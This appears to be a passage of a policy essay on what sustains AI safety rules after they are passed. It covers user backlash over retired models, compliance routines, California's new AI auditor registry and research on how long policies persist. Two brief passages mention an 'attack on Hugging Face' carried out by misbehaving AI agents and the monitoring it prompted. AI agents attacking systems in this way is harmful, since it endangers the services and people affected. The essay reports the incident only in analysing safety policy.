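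Uber's customers had even less at stake in 2015, but they got their way, at least for a time. Mayor Bill de Blasio of New York wanted to limit how many cars ride-hailing companies could add each year. Uber put a "de Blasio" option in its app that showed riders the long waits it predicted under the cap, with a button for sending the city a complaint. It also ran television advertisements. On 22 July the city dropped the plan and agreed to a four-month study of traffic instead (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Uber wins round 1 in fight with NYC mayor*).

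Uber's protest button eased Olson's collective action problem by letting riders protest in a few seconds. The same screen showed a predicted loss and named the politician responsible. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) describes Uber as a surrogate for scattered riders and drivers who had no independent power. That role also let Uber choose which demands it helped riders make, and it did not offer them a button for demanding stricter checks on drivers.

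In August 2018 New York capped ride-hailing cars after all. Uber had more riders in the city by then, so the number of users cannot explain the different result. The debate had turned to congestion and the poverty of drivers, several of whom had killed themselves. A company can mobilise its users quickly, but it may not be able to keep the debate focused on convenience.

Timing also mattered. Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, explains that German taxi associations went to court almost as soon as Uber's low-cost service arrived in April 2014. A court issued a nationwide injunction that September, before enough people relied on the service to fight for it. American cities mostly acted after Uber had built a loyal following. Similarly, a government will find it easier to delay an AI model that nobody has used than to withdraw one that millions use every day.

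### When consumers side with the company

Politicians may leave a popular company alone without any lobbying, because they fear angering people who depend on it. Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, call this platform power. People also depend on their electricity company, but they want the government to restrain it because they fear high prices. Amazon and Google seem to save their customers money and trouble, so customers are more likely to see regulation as the threat. As evidence, Culpepper and Thelen cite a 2018 Pew survey of 4,734 American adults. In it, 56% wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, even if that limited freedom of information, while only 39% wanted the government to do so.

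This alliance can break down in two ways. Users may find that the company has been working against them, as many Europeans did in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from the big internet companies. The revelations helped strengthen the European privacy law then under negotiation. Users may also start to think as citizens instead of customers. A Danish union made comic videos about a fictional Uber enthusiast whose colleagues and mother-in-law show him how the service undermines the welfare state. The videos drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people and helped shift the dispute to whether Uber's drivers paid their taxes.

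Unelected officials are also harder to sway. In 2015 Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free but limited internet service in India and urged people to write to the telecoms regulator in support. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning a consultation into an opinion poll, and in February 2016 it ruled against the service. Culpepper and Thelen expect courts and competition authorities to restrain the platforms for longer than consumers will, because consumers' anger soon fades.

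Culpepper and Thelen's theory fits some AI rules better than others. They concede that consumers have no reason to oppose a regulation that leaves a service as convenient as before. The incident reporting required by California's SB 53 does this, so a developer would have trouble persuading users that the law had made its chatbot worse. It would find it much easier to turn users against a ban on a popular model.

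### What AI users have protested about

When a rule prevents a catastrophe, nobody can identify the people it saved. Suppose a testing requirement cuts the yearly chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people from 2% to 1%, but also takes a chatbot away from 500,000 people. The requirement saves 100 lives a year on average, but nobody can know that they are one of the 100, while all 500,000 users know that they lost the chatbot.

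People have protested hard over the loss of a model, even when a newer one was available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which many users valued for its warmth, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After complaints it restored the older model for paying subscribers, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which is several hundred thousand people on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

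More than 20,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, and some of its Chinese users wrote to OpenAI investors Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. Researcher Huiqian Lai reviewed more than 40,000 English-language #keep4o posts from August to October 2025. Of the nearly 1,500 posts Lai analyzed more closely, over a fifth called the model a companion.

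Users also had reasons besides attachment to object to GPT-4o's removal. Some of those in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) had built their work around the model, and one called its sudden removal a huge blow to business. Others thought customers should be able to choose their model as a matter of principle. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts by subject. About 30% dealt with what the model had been like to use or how OpenAI had behaved, and another theme was users' rights and the limits of a provider's power to change its models. So a few users did want something like a rule, but its purpose would be to keep a product available, and it could conflict with a safety rule that required the product's withdrawal.

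These protests delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months but did not establish any general protection for old models. Users complained again in November 2026 when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). A company can restore a model to calm its customers and then retire it once most of them have stopped using it.

#### When a government causes the loss

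China provides a test of how users react when they lose a product because of a rule. Regulations that took effect on 15 July 2026 prohibit AI services from inducing emotional dependence or damaging users' real relationships, and from providing virtual partners to minors. NDTV's *Like My Lover* reports that they exempt work assistants, study aids and other services without continuing emotional interaction. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent responded by suspending custom companions for adults as well as minors.

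Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reported that ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, alone had more than 8 million custom agents in May 2024. There is no newer count of agents, but Doubao's monthly users grew from 26 million at that time to 382 million by June 2026. Doubao gave users until 15 October to move their companions to another app before it deleted them.

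Chinese users of AI companions lost something important to them, on a known date, because of a published regulation. Many complaints followed. Some people deleted the apps in protest, and others started a campaign urging users to telephone the authorities and the companies, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). In early September the deletion date had not changed. This is weak evidence of what would happen in a democracy, where angry users can vote, and Culpepper and Thelen expect platform power to depend on representative government.

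The Chinese case also shows that users can blame a company for how it complies with a rule. One student who lost her AI companion told Sixth Tone that she understood the regulatory pressure but objected to how abruptly the platform had acted. Companies that go further than a rule requires can make it look harsher than it is. A developer that wanted a rule repealed could comply in the way that most annoys its users and tell them which politician to call. Uber did something similar with a rule that had not yet passed.

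### Users who gain from a rule

The table compares what people would notice when a rule takes effect with what they would notice if it ended.

| Rule | When it takes effect | If it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential incident reports | Nothing | Nothing |
| A wait before a new model's release | The model arrives later | New models arrive sooner |
| An order to withdraw a model in use | Users lose a tool or companion | The model may return |
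| A ban on companion chatbots for children | Teenagers lose a companion, and parents gain a safeguard | Parents lose the safeguard |
| Human review of automated decisions | People whom a system turns down can appeal | They lose the appeal |

Only the rules on companion chatbots and automated decisions give people a benefit they would notice losing. The public would probably notice the repeal of rules on incident reports and release delays only after an accident that those rules might have prevented.

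Parents are the most promising defenders of an AI rule. Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Families had been suing it, and child-safety advocates praised the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* collects posts from distraught teenagers, one of whom wrote of crying for days. But parents, unlike these teenagers, can vote. They can also point to an identifiable harm, because some of the families suing Character.AI have lost children.

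A right to challenge automated decisions, such as the human review in Colorado's 2024 law, mostly protects people who don't use the product. When a company screens job applications with AI, the company is the customer. Rejected applicants lose no convenience when the product is regulated, so their only interest is in being protected. But they are badly placed to organise, because they may not know that a machine rejected them, they rarely meet one another, and most stop caring about the rule once they find a job.

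Business customers are better organised, and some want proof that a developer has followed the rules. A bank that uses a chatbot to advise customers will have to answer for the chatbot's mistakes, and a legal standard saves it from inspecting every supplier itself. However, a large bank can demand much the same proof in a contract, so repeal would hurt it less than it would a parent or a job applicant, who have no contract. The same bank may also oppose any rule that could interrupt its use of a model it has built into its business.

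### What voters want, and whether it matters

Most American adults say they want AI regulated. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked 3,128 adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. About 80% chose maintaining the rules and 9% chose speed. In August 2024, Pew asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. The results, published in April 2025, were 58% for "not far enough" and 21% for "too far". These questions are more useful than the Heartland survey cited in Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), in which 72% of American adults had concerns about AI, because people can worry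 about AI without wanting any particular law.

Gallup's 80% is close to the 83% who opposed repealing net neutrality, a majority that did not save the federal rule. Polls measure how many people hold an opinion, but legislators also need to know how many will vote on it. Gallup also asked people to accept slower development, which would not deprive most of them of anything they already have. Support might be much lower for a rule that led a company to withdraw their favourite model.

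Some evidence suggests that public opinion has begun to affect elections and laws. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia dropped a broad bill on AI and children's safety under pressure from the industry and the White House. He then defeated a state senator backed by Leading the Future, a political network with more than $100 million from OpenAI's president and two venture capitalists. He now plans to revive the bill. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, which summarises a Politico report from September 2026, says lawmakers increasingly see fighting the industry as an electoral advantage. Even the head of an industry group said legislators had become keener on regulation as polls turned against AI. Rhode Island enacted safeguards for chatbots in June 2026, and a Maryland senator whose earlier AI bills had stalled expects a children's chatbot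 bill to do better next year.

One state race is weak evidence of why people voted as they did, but legislators may act on what they think it showed. The effect of public opinion is also hard to separate from that of organisation. PYMNTS reports that groups in favour of stricter rules can now afford a permanent presence in state capitals, and that some receive support connected to Anthropic. Olson would have expected this kind of organisation to be necessary. The support also means that some of the groups representing the public partly depend on a company the rules would cover.

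Many of the voters who want AI regulated hardly use it. In early 2025 only 34% of American adults surveyed by Pew said they had ever used ChatGPT, though the share has surely risen since. People who don't use AI have no product to lose, so they are not part of the alliance between consumers and platforms. AI can still harm them, for example if they lose a job to it or a data centre is built near their home. Opposition to data centres has put pressure even on governors who used to be receptive to the industry, including Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Greg Abbott of Texas.

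A new data centre can easily provoke lasting political opposition because it is large and visible, and residents can trace it to the officials who approved it. But the people who oppose it may not care about frontier safety. A governor could satisfy them with limits on electricity and land use while letting the legislature drop an incident-reporting duty that most of them have never heard of.

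## Compliance routines and the people whose work depends on them

If a legislature repealed an incident-reporting duty that most voters had never heard of, developers might keep writing the reports for years. The staff who write them would still be employed, and the software that flags incidents would still be running. Someone inside the company would have to decide to stop, and might gain little by doing so.

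### Why obedience can outlast enforcement

Suppose a law leads a developer to add a step to its release checklist requiring a safety manager to confirm in writing that the tests are finished. The resulting delays cost the company money every year, which it could save by removing the step if the law were repealed. But the engineer who proposes removing it keeps none of the savings and will be blamed if a dangerous model gets out the following month. The step may therefore stay, even though the company as a whole would be better off without it. Compliance staff make removal even less likely, because they know the procedure better than anyone who wants to cut it and can find new reasons to keep it after the law is gone.

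Contracts can also repeat a legal requirement. For example, a developer might promise a bank in a three-year contract to report incidents within 15 days. If the state repeals its own 15-day rule after one year, the developer still owes the bank two more years of reports, and the bank can sue to get them. But the bank may agree to drop the clause at renewal in return for a lower price, and the public never sees the reports the bank receives.

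Companies may also follow a strict rule outside the place that made it, because one procedure is often cheaper than two. Suppose a developer sells in a strict state and a lax one. Using the strict procedure for all customers costs 10 a year, while separate procedures cost 7 for the strict state and 5 for the lax one, or 12 in total. The developer will use the strict procedure everywhere. Mondaq similarly advises developers to design their incident response around the tightest deadline in any of the three states with frontier laws, which is 24 hours when lives are in danger. The effect disappears if the strict state repeals its rule. If using the lax procedure for all customers costs 6, the developer then saves 4 a year by switching to it.

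### Affirmative action offices, 1965 to 2026

The longest record of such routines comes from American employers. In September 1965 President Lyndon Johnson signed Executive Order 11246, which prohibited federal contractors from discriminating by race, creed, colour or national origin and told them to take "affirmative action" to treat people equally. He added sex to the list in 1967. By the early 1970s, Labor Department rules required contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more to write a plan every year. Each plan compared the number of women and minorities in each kind of job with the number of qualified people available, and set goals and timetables where the company fell short. The department could bar a company from federal contracts, though it rarely did.

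The order gave employers little idea of how to comply. The sociologist Frank Dobbin shows in *Inventing Equal Opportunity* (2009) that corporate personnel managers largely defined compliance themselves. They told executives that a company could protect itself by opening an equal opportunity office, advertising vacancies internally, writing job descriptions and evaluating staff on standard forms. Companies needed people to run each new programme, so the personnel profession grew along with the law.

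Under President Reagan, the Labor Department enforced the order much less. In 1985 his attorney general, Edwin Meese, pressed for a new version that would have ended the requirement for numerical goals. Large companies had complained for years about the paperwork, much of which the change would have removed, but the National Association of Manufacturers opposed it. In a survey of the heads of more than 120 large companies, reported in *Fortune* that September, about 95% planned to keep using numerical objectives whatever the government required. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had many smaller members, was more sympathetic to Meese, as were construction contractors. Reagan never signed the new order. Besides the large companies, his own labor secretary and many members of Congress from both parties wanted to keep the goals.

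Large companies took this side only partly out of habit. Employees could still sue them for discrimination under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and an affirmative action office helped with the defence. Government-required goals were also easier to justify to white men who felt passed over than goals a company had chosen itself. Dobbin emphasises the personnel specialists, who responded to weaker enforcement by giving their programmes a commercial purpose. From the late 1980s, they increasingly called the work diversity management and recommended it as a way to find and keep talented staff.

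#### Workplaces that left the programme

The order stayed in force, so the 95% in the *Fortune* survey never had to act on their answer. The economist Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) provides a better test, because it followed workplaces that stopped being federal contractors and so no longer fell under the order. Five years after a workplace first came under the order, the Black share of its employees was about 0.8 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. That share kept growing at a similar pace after the workplace stopped being a contractor.

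Miller attributes this partly to better ways to screen applicants, which employers developed under the order and had no reason to abandon afterwards. In the game between two developers, a rule became self-enforcing once new tools made care cheaper, and something similar seems to have happened here. The result is strong evidence that conduct can outlast a legal duty, but the Civil Rights Act still applied to these employers, and some may have hoped to win federal contracts again.

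#### What happened after revocation

On 21 January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14173 revoked Executive Order 11246 and gave contractors 90 days in which they could still follow the old rules. It also required contractors to certify that they ran no diversity programmes that breached anti-discrimination law. A false certificate could expose them to a suit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. The numerical goals that had helped protect contractors for half a century could now put them at legal risk.

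Many companies cut back their diversity efforts within weeks. Google told its staff in February 2025 that it would drop its hiring targets for under-represented groups, and mentioned its position as a federal contractor. The *Financial Times* found that most of the large companies whose new annual reports it examined had cut references to diversity. The number of Fortune 500 companies taking part in the Human Rights Campaign's yearly rating of workplace policies on gay and transgender staff fell by about two-thirds between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Others kept their programmes. Two days after the revocation, Costco's shareholders voted by more than 98% against a proposal that questioned its diversity programme. Nearly half of the executives surveyed by the employment law firm Littler early in 2025 were not considering new cutbacks.

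Most of these measures show what companies were willing to display, which may differ from how they hire. The retreat also began before the revocation. Conservative activists had been suing and boycotting companies since the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023, and Meta closed its diversity programmes eleven days before the order was revoked. Less visible routines, such as written job descriptions and complaint procedures, have probably survived much better than the goals. But their survival is weak evidence of habit, because companies still need them to defend themselves against claims under the Civil Rights Act. Contractors must also still take affirmative action for disabled workers and veterans, under statutes of 1973 and 1974 that a president cannot revoke.

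The routines therefore lasted through weak enforcement, and in Miller's workplaces through no enforcement of the order at all. But employers dropped many of the most visible ones when the government began to treat them as possible offences. Repealing an AI safety law would normally be more like what happened in Miller's workplaces, because developers could still choose to report incidents. The comparison is encouraging only if reporting, like better screening, turns out to benefit the company that does it.

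### Safety frameworks and incident procedures

Routines at AI developers are much younger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It is the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and it also covers the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. According to Mondaq, it is designed for all three state laws, although the duties in New York and Illinois had not yet begun when OpenAI published it.

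OpenAI uses one document to comply with several laws, so repealing any one of them would save it very little. If the framework costs 10 a year to maintain and each of four laws adds 1 for its own requirements, repealing one law would save only 1. A national law that displaced three of them could save 3, or more if it also made the common work unnecessary. Overlapping laws therefore protect the compliance routine from piecemeal repeal, but they also give the company a reason to prefer a change that removes several at once.

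OpenAI also has an older, voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework. In its announcement, OpenAI calls this policy the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices beyond what the law requires. The new document applies the relevant parts of the policy to specific legal obligations. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic has a similar pair of documents. If the laws disappeared, OpenAI could drop the legal document and keep testing as before. It could also relax its voluntary practices while the laws remained, and the legal document would still be accurate. The legal document is therefore a poor guide to how much of the company's safety work depends on the law.

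Incident procedures are probably more likely than the documents to survive repeal. After the attack on Hugging Face, a developer hardly needs a statute to see why it should detect misbehaving agents, so it would most likely keep the monitoring software and the people who watch it. The employers Miller studied kept hiring methods that helped them, while many contractors in 2025 gave up the targets and public statements that had become a liability. Developers might similarly keep the monitoring but stop reporting incidents to outsiders.

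### A profession with an interest in audits

Compliance staff can defend a routine inside the company, but they can rarely lobby against their employer. Independent auditors can lobby against the company, and they belong to what the political scientists Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons call an instrument constituency, a network of people and organisations that develop, promote and maintain a particular policy tool. Voß and Simons studied emissions trading, which attracted environmental economists, consultants, think tanks and companies that expected to do business in the new markets. Some members believe the tool works, some expect jobs or influence from it, and many have both motives. Because the tool unites them, they may look for new problems to apply it to, even where another tool would work better. The personnel specialists Dobbin studied did much the same when they moved from affirmative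 action to diversity management.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that gave AI auditors legal recognition. Under one of them, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors will be able to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. Such an audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors will pay an annual fee, and the state can remove them from the register for misconduct. They may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

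Under the other law, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations, a higher rank, if they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The statutes gave the state until 2028 and 2029 to set all this up, but Newsom brought much of the work forward to 2027 in an executive order nine days later. In the order, he also asked experts whether these organisations should work on site at frontier laboratories, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

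#### Where the customers come from

Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone, but SB 813 offers an incentive to be audited. If somebody sues over harm that an AI system caused, an audit of the company to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat such an audit as a mitigating factor, and advises investors to ask whether a company has had one. Other statutes, including the Illinois law, do require companies to hire outsiders. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, also requires independent child safety audits of companies that operate companion chatbots.

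The registry could also make later audit mandates easier to pass, an unusual kind of policy feedback in which a rule's defenders organise before the rule exists. California legislators had tried to put independent audits into at least five bills, including SB 53, but none of the audit provisions had been enacted by July 2026, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The committee found a likely reason in a letter from the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations, who called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked professional standards. That objection will be much weaker once the state has a list of registered auditors with rules on their independence. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* openly described the list as preparation in case the law later required audits.

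#### Who backed the laws

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored SB 813, and the auditing firm Eticas supported it. The head of another audit firm, BABL AI, testified for the registry bill and also represented an international association of auditors at the hearing. Many supporters had no obvious business interest, including Oakland Privacy and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Independent verification is also spreading. Ohio legislators have a bill on independent verification organisations, Connecticut has a pilot programme, and a federal discussion draft from June 2026 would license such organisations to check frontier developers twice a year.

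The largest developers were late to support the two bills. Anthropic endorsed them in August, and OpenAI only hours before Newsom signed them, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*, which cites Politico for Anthropic's position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), presented the company's support as part of a plan to back state laws until Congress adopts national ones. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. When it came to support SB 53 the month before, an expert in Fortune (2026) suggested that stronger state rules might hold back its competitors.

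Trade associations opposed the bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance objected to a California-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected to a planned seven-member commission, which in its view could not have the expertise to set standards for every use of AI. The final version of SB 813 drops the commission and the two levels of safety standard it would have published. Instead, the agency will identify existing standards with the help of working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Audit firms can still prosper because auditors kept their new status, but people who supported the bill for the sake of safety lost a good deal when it dropped the public body that would have decided what a safe system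 looks like.

#### How much auditors could do to save a rule

Auditors gain less from a mandatory audit than developers lose by paying for it. Suppose ten developers each pay $3 million a year, and audit firms keep 15% of their fees as profit. Repeal would save the developers $30 million a year and cost the audit firms' owners $4.5 million. The firms' staff would lose too, but most could find other work. If only the money at stake mattered, the auditors would be outmatched. They have a better chance of keeping the mandate if developers hardly care about the fee, which is only 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

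Accountants could add to the political support for keeping AI audit requirements. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants in good standing as already meeting some of its requirements on independence and reporting, and the Assembly committee's July amendments to SB 813 gave accountancy bodies a larger role in setting standards. Accounting firms have clients and professional associations in every state. If auditing AI becomes a normal part of their business, a legislature that wants to end the requirements will face a much more established profession than today's AI auditors.

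Auditors have an interest in audits taking place, but not necessarily in audits finding problems. SB 813 lets a developer pay its own assessor at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. This condition does not remove the soft pressure that Saurous described to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Even an assessor that takes no fee can depend on the company it examines. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The investigators also used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Anthropic's policy framework, published in June, suggests government or pooled funding so that no evaluator relies on a single developer, but neither Californian law provides such funding.

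### Paperwork or safety

A compliance routine can last for decades without protecting anyone. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in *Working Law* (2016) that this is largely what happened with American civil rights law. In her account, a vague law leads employers to create visible signs of compliance, such as a written policy, an office or a complaints procedure. Lawyers and personnel managers recommend these to other employers, until everyone expects a fair company to have them. Judges then start to treat them as evidence that a company is fair, often without asking whether they work, and so companies help to define what the law means. Edelman and colleagues examined about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures.

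The same could happen with California's AI law. Large developers write their own frameworks under SB 53, so they will probably copy one another's and come to regard the common version as sufficient. SB 813 makes an audit relevant but "not conclusive" when somebody sues over harm, which should stop a judge from accepting it as a complete defence. But the judges Edelman studied were not told to defer to employers either. They did so because the employers' structures looked reasonable and were hard for an outsider to assess. A judge with no training in machine learning may find a signed audit report at least as persuasive.

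An organisation's daily work can also be more careful than its words suggest. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at early-stage AI startups. The entrepreneurs often marketed their products with claims they privately thought exaggerated, while trying to keep their technical work rigorous. The study is mostly about marketing, but it is a reason not to assume that people behind a hollow document are doing careless work.

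The best evidence suggests that some compliance structures work better than others. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared 708 American workplaces over three decades in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Diversity training did little to bring more women and Black people into management. Workplaces made the broadest progress when they made particular people responsible for it, through a plan, a committee or a full-time member of staff, and their training then worked better too. This is consistent with Edelman's account, which describes what courts accept and doesn't claim that every compliance office is useless. For an AI developer, the practical question is whether the person who signs the safety checklist can stop a release. Illinois's auditors will have to examine this, because their reports must assess how far each developer has empowered the senior staff responsible.

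#### What a written duty lets people enforce

Even a document that a company wrote for show can be used against it. Suppose a company promises in its framework that a particular team will finish testing for cyberattack risks before any release, and an engineer sees a model go out with the tests half done. She can point to a breach of a published commitment that SB 53 makes binding, whereas without the document her manager could dismiss her worry as a difference of opinion. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks and failures to meet the act's disclosure requirements. The California Governor's Office (2025) says that the act protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks.

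Legislators weakened both these protections and the act's penalties before the bill passed. A list of amendments by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic has argued that the law should explicitly forbid a laboratory from lying about its compliance with its framework, which would give the Attorney General a specific violation to prove. The good-faith exception makes such a violation harder to prove, since an executive who signed an inaccurate report can say she believed it.

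The strength of the reply to Edelman therefore depends on how precisely a company commits itself. An engineer or a court can check whether a company kept a promise to run a named test before release, but they can check very little if it promised only "appropriate" testing. A company's lawyers will usually prefer the vaguer promise. The reply also depends on the law remaining in force. If California repealed SB 53, a developer could leave the same framework on its website, and customers might still rely on it. But the Attorney General could no longer seek the act's penalties for a breach, and an engineer who reported one would lose the act's protection.

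## Rules that last without defenders

Rules may last because nobody revisits them, rather than because companies, auditors and users have a stake in keeping them. Repeal takes effort, and most people lose interest in an issue after the vote.

### What happened after close votes

The best evidence for this rival explanation comes from a November 2023 paper by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff on whether policy choices still make a difference decades later. He gave the example of Oregon, which had an income tax while neighbouring Washington did not, apparently because of choices made almost a century earlier. To see how typical this was, he traced what happened to more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900.

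Freitas-Groff compared proposals that narrowly passed with proposals that narrowly failed, using only results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Comparing all proposals would have told him little, because popular policies are more likely to pass and also more likely to be in force decades later even if they fail the first time. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains that his method, regression discontinuity, applies where crossing a fixed threshold, such as 50% of the vote, decides what happens. A proposal that wins 50.3% of the vote has almost the same support as one that wins 49.7%, and bad weather could have reversed either result. Any large difference between the two groups decades later is therefore probably an effect of the vote itself.

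A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The failed policies that came into force mostly did so in the first few years or decades. The gap was already about 40 points after 20 years, according to Stanford IRiSS, and was still that wide after a century. Policy persistence is measured by this gap rather than by the 80%, because the first vote would have made no lasting difference if 80% of the failed policies had also come into force.

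The gap understates the effect of passing a policy, because supporters of a defeated policy often try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that towns where a land-conservation vote narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more such votes on average. Suppose 80% of policies that pass at any attempt are in force a century later, but only 20% of those whose supporters give up after one defeat. If a third of the defeated policies pass at a second attempt, 40% of the defeated group will be in force (a third of 80% plus two-thirds of 20%). The gap between the two groups is then 40 points, even though passing at some point raises a policy's chance of being in force by 60 points. Freitas-Groff's own adjustment for repeated attempts also gives about 60 points, on the assumption that winning has the same effect at a later attempt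 as at the first.

### Why so few people return to an old law

Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist because people stop paying attention to them. A subject reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then drifts back to normal. If people care enough to force another vote in only one year out of 200, and half of those votes go against the existing policy, as one might expect when the public is evenly divided, the chance of repeal is 0.25% a year. At that rate, 78% of policies will still be in force after a century, without anyone having to defend them between votes. On this account, the few people who propose a change can settle a policy for decades.

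As this explanation predicts, policies were less persistent if they directly affected more people or had attracted more news coverage before the campaign. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies changed people's minds or built their own support over time. Persistence was about the same for policies with large and small effects on state budgets, and it increased when he left out policies that had arguably become obsolete, so the result is not explained by trivial laws that nobody had bothered to remove.

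These results fit poorly with the argument that rules last because people have a stake in them. In Coate and Morris's model, a policy lasts because a firm has adapted to it, so one might expect policies to persist more where more people have had to adapt. Freitas-Groff found that policies affecting more people persisted less. But the number of people affected is a poor measure of what is at stake, since five utilities with expensive equipment may defend a rule harder than a million households that each save a few dollars. His sample also has too few policies of any one kind, such as pollution rules, to show whether business regulation is different. The study is good evidence that rules can last without defenders, but weak evidence about rules in which a few companies have a lot at stake.

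### From referendums to AI rules

AI companies are unlikely to forget the rules that apply to them, because they employ people to track legislation full time, and those people will still be doing so after voters have moved on. Public neglect can therefore keep in place an incident-reporting duty that costs a large developer very little, but probably not a mandatory delay before release, which costs the developer money with every model.

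AI rules are also easier to bargain over than most referendum questions, which voters can only accept or reject. Freitas-Groff found that failed bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and taxes showed a similar pattern. Likewise, Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. If legislators tend to reach a compromise whether or not the first bill passes, winning the first vote matters less than it did in the referendums.

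Some AI laws passed by wide margins. Illinois's SB 315 passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Mondaq. Results from close votes may not apply to such laws. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) makes this point about school-spending referendums, where narrow approval raised local house prices but decisive approval might have had a different effect. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, passing a policy with more than 55% support made about 25% less difference after a century, because such policies are more likely to pass eventually. If SB 315 had failed in 2026, Illinois would probably have adopted something similar within a few years. So a popular AI law may last a long time even though passing it early made little difference.

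Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums, so the result is not limited to American ballots. How quickly AI changes is a bigger problem for the comparison. Even in the referendums, most of the later changes came in the first few decades, and AI may change more in five years than most of the referendums' subjects did in fifty. His 80% should therefore not be read as a forecast for SB 53.

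### Programmes and policies that lost their support

American federal programmes have been much less stable. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) examined all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. They rejected the common view that such programmes are almost impossible to kill. Programmes were changed or ended more often when control of Congress switched parties, and many ended in the first year of the Reagan administration.

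Annual funding votes probably explain part of the contrast with the referendums. Congress has to fund many programmes every year, so legislators return to them whether or not the public cares. A duty on companies needs no such vote, but the officials who enforce it need a budget. SB 53's reporting duty could therefore stay in force because legislators don't revisit it, as many referendum policies have, while the office that reads the reports faces budget cuts, as federal programmes do.

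A policy can also turn people against it. Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argued that this negative feedback is likely to be common, although most research had looked for policies that strengthen their own support. In 2015 they described three ways it can happen. A policy may cause unexpected losses for groups organised enough to react. Politicians may benefit from appealing to voters who fear losing something because of it. People who tolerated the policy for lack of anything better may turn against it when new alternatives appear.

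Farmers, fuel makers and environmental groups all favored the European Union's support for biofuels at first. Some of them turned against it as its effects on land use and food prices became clearer, and the EU reduced its support without ending it. Galvin and Thurston, in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, caution that new policies don't automatically create the conditions for their own survival, since some never take hold and others unravel.

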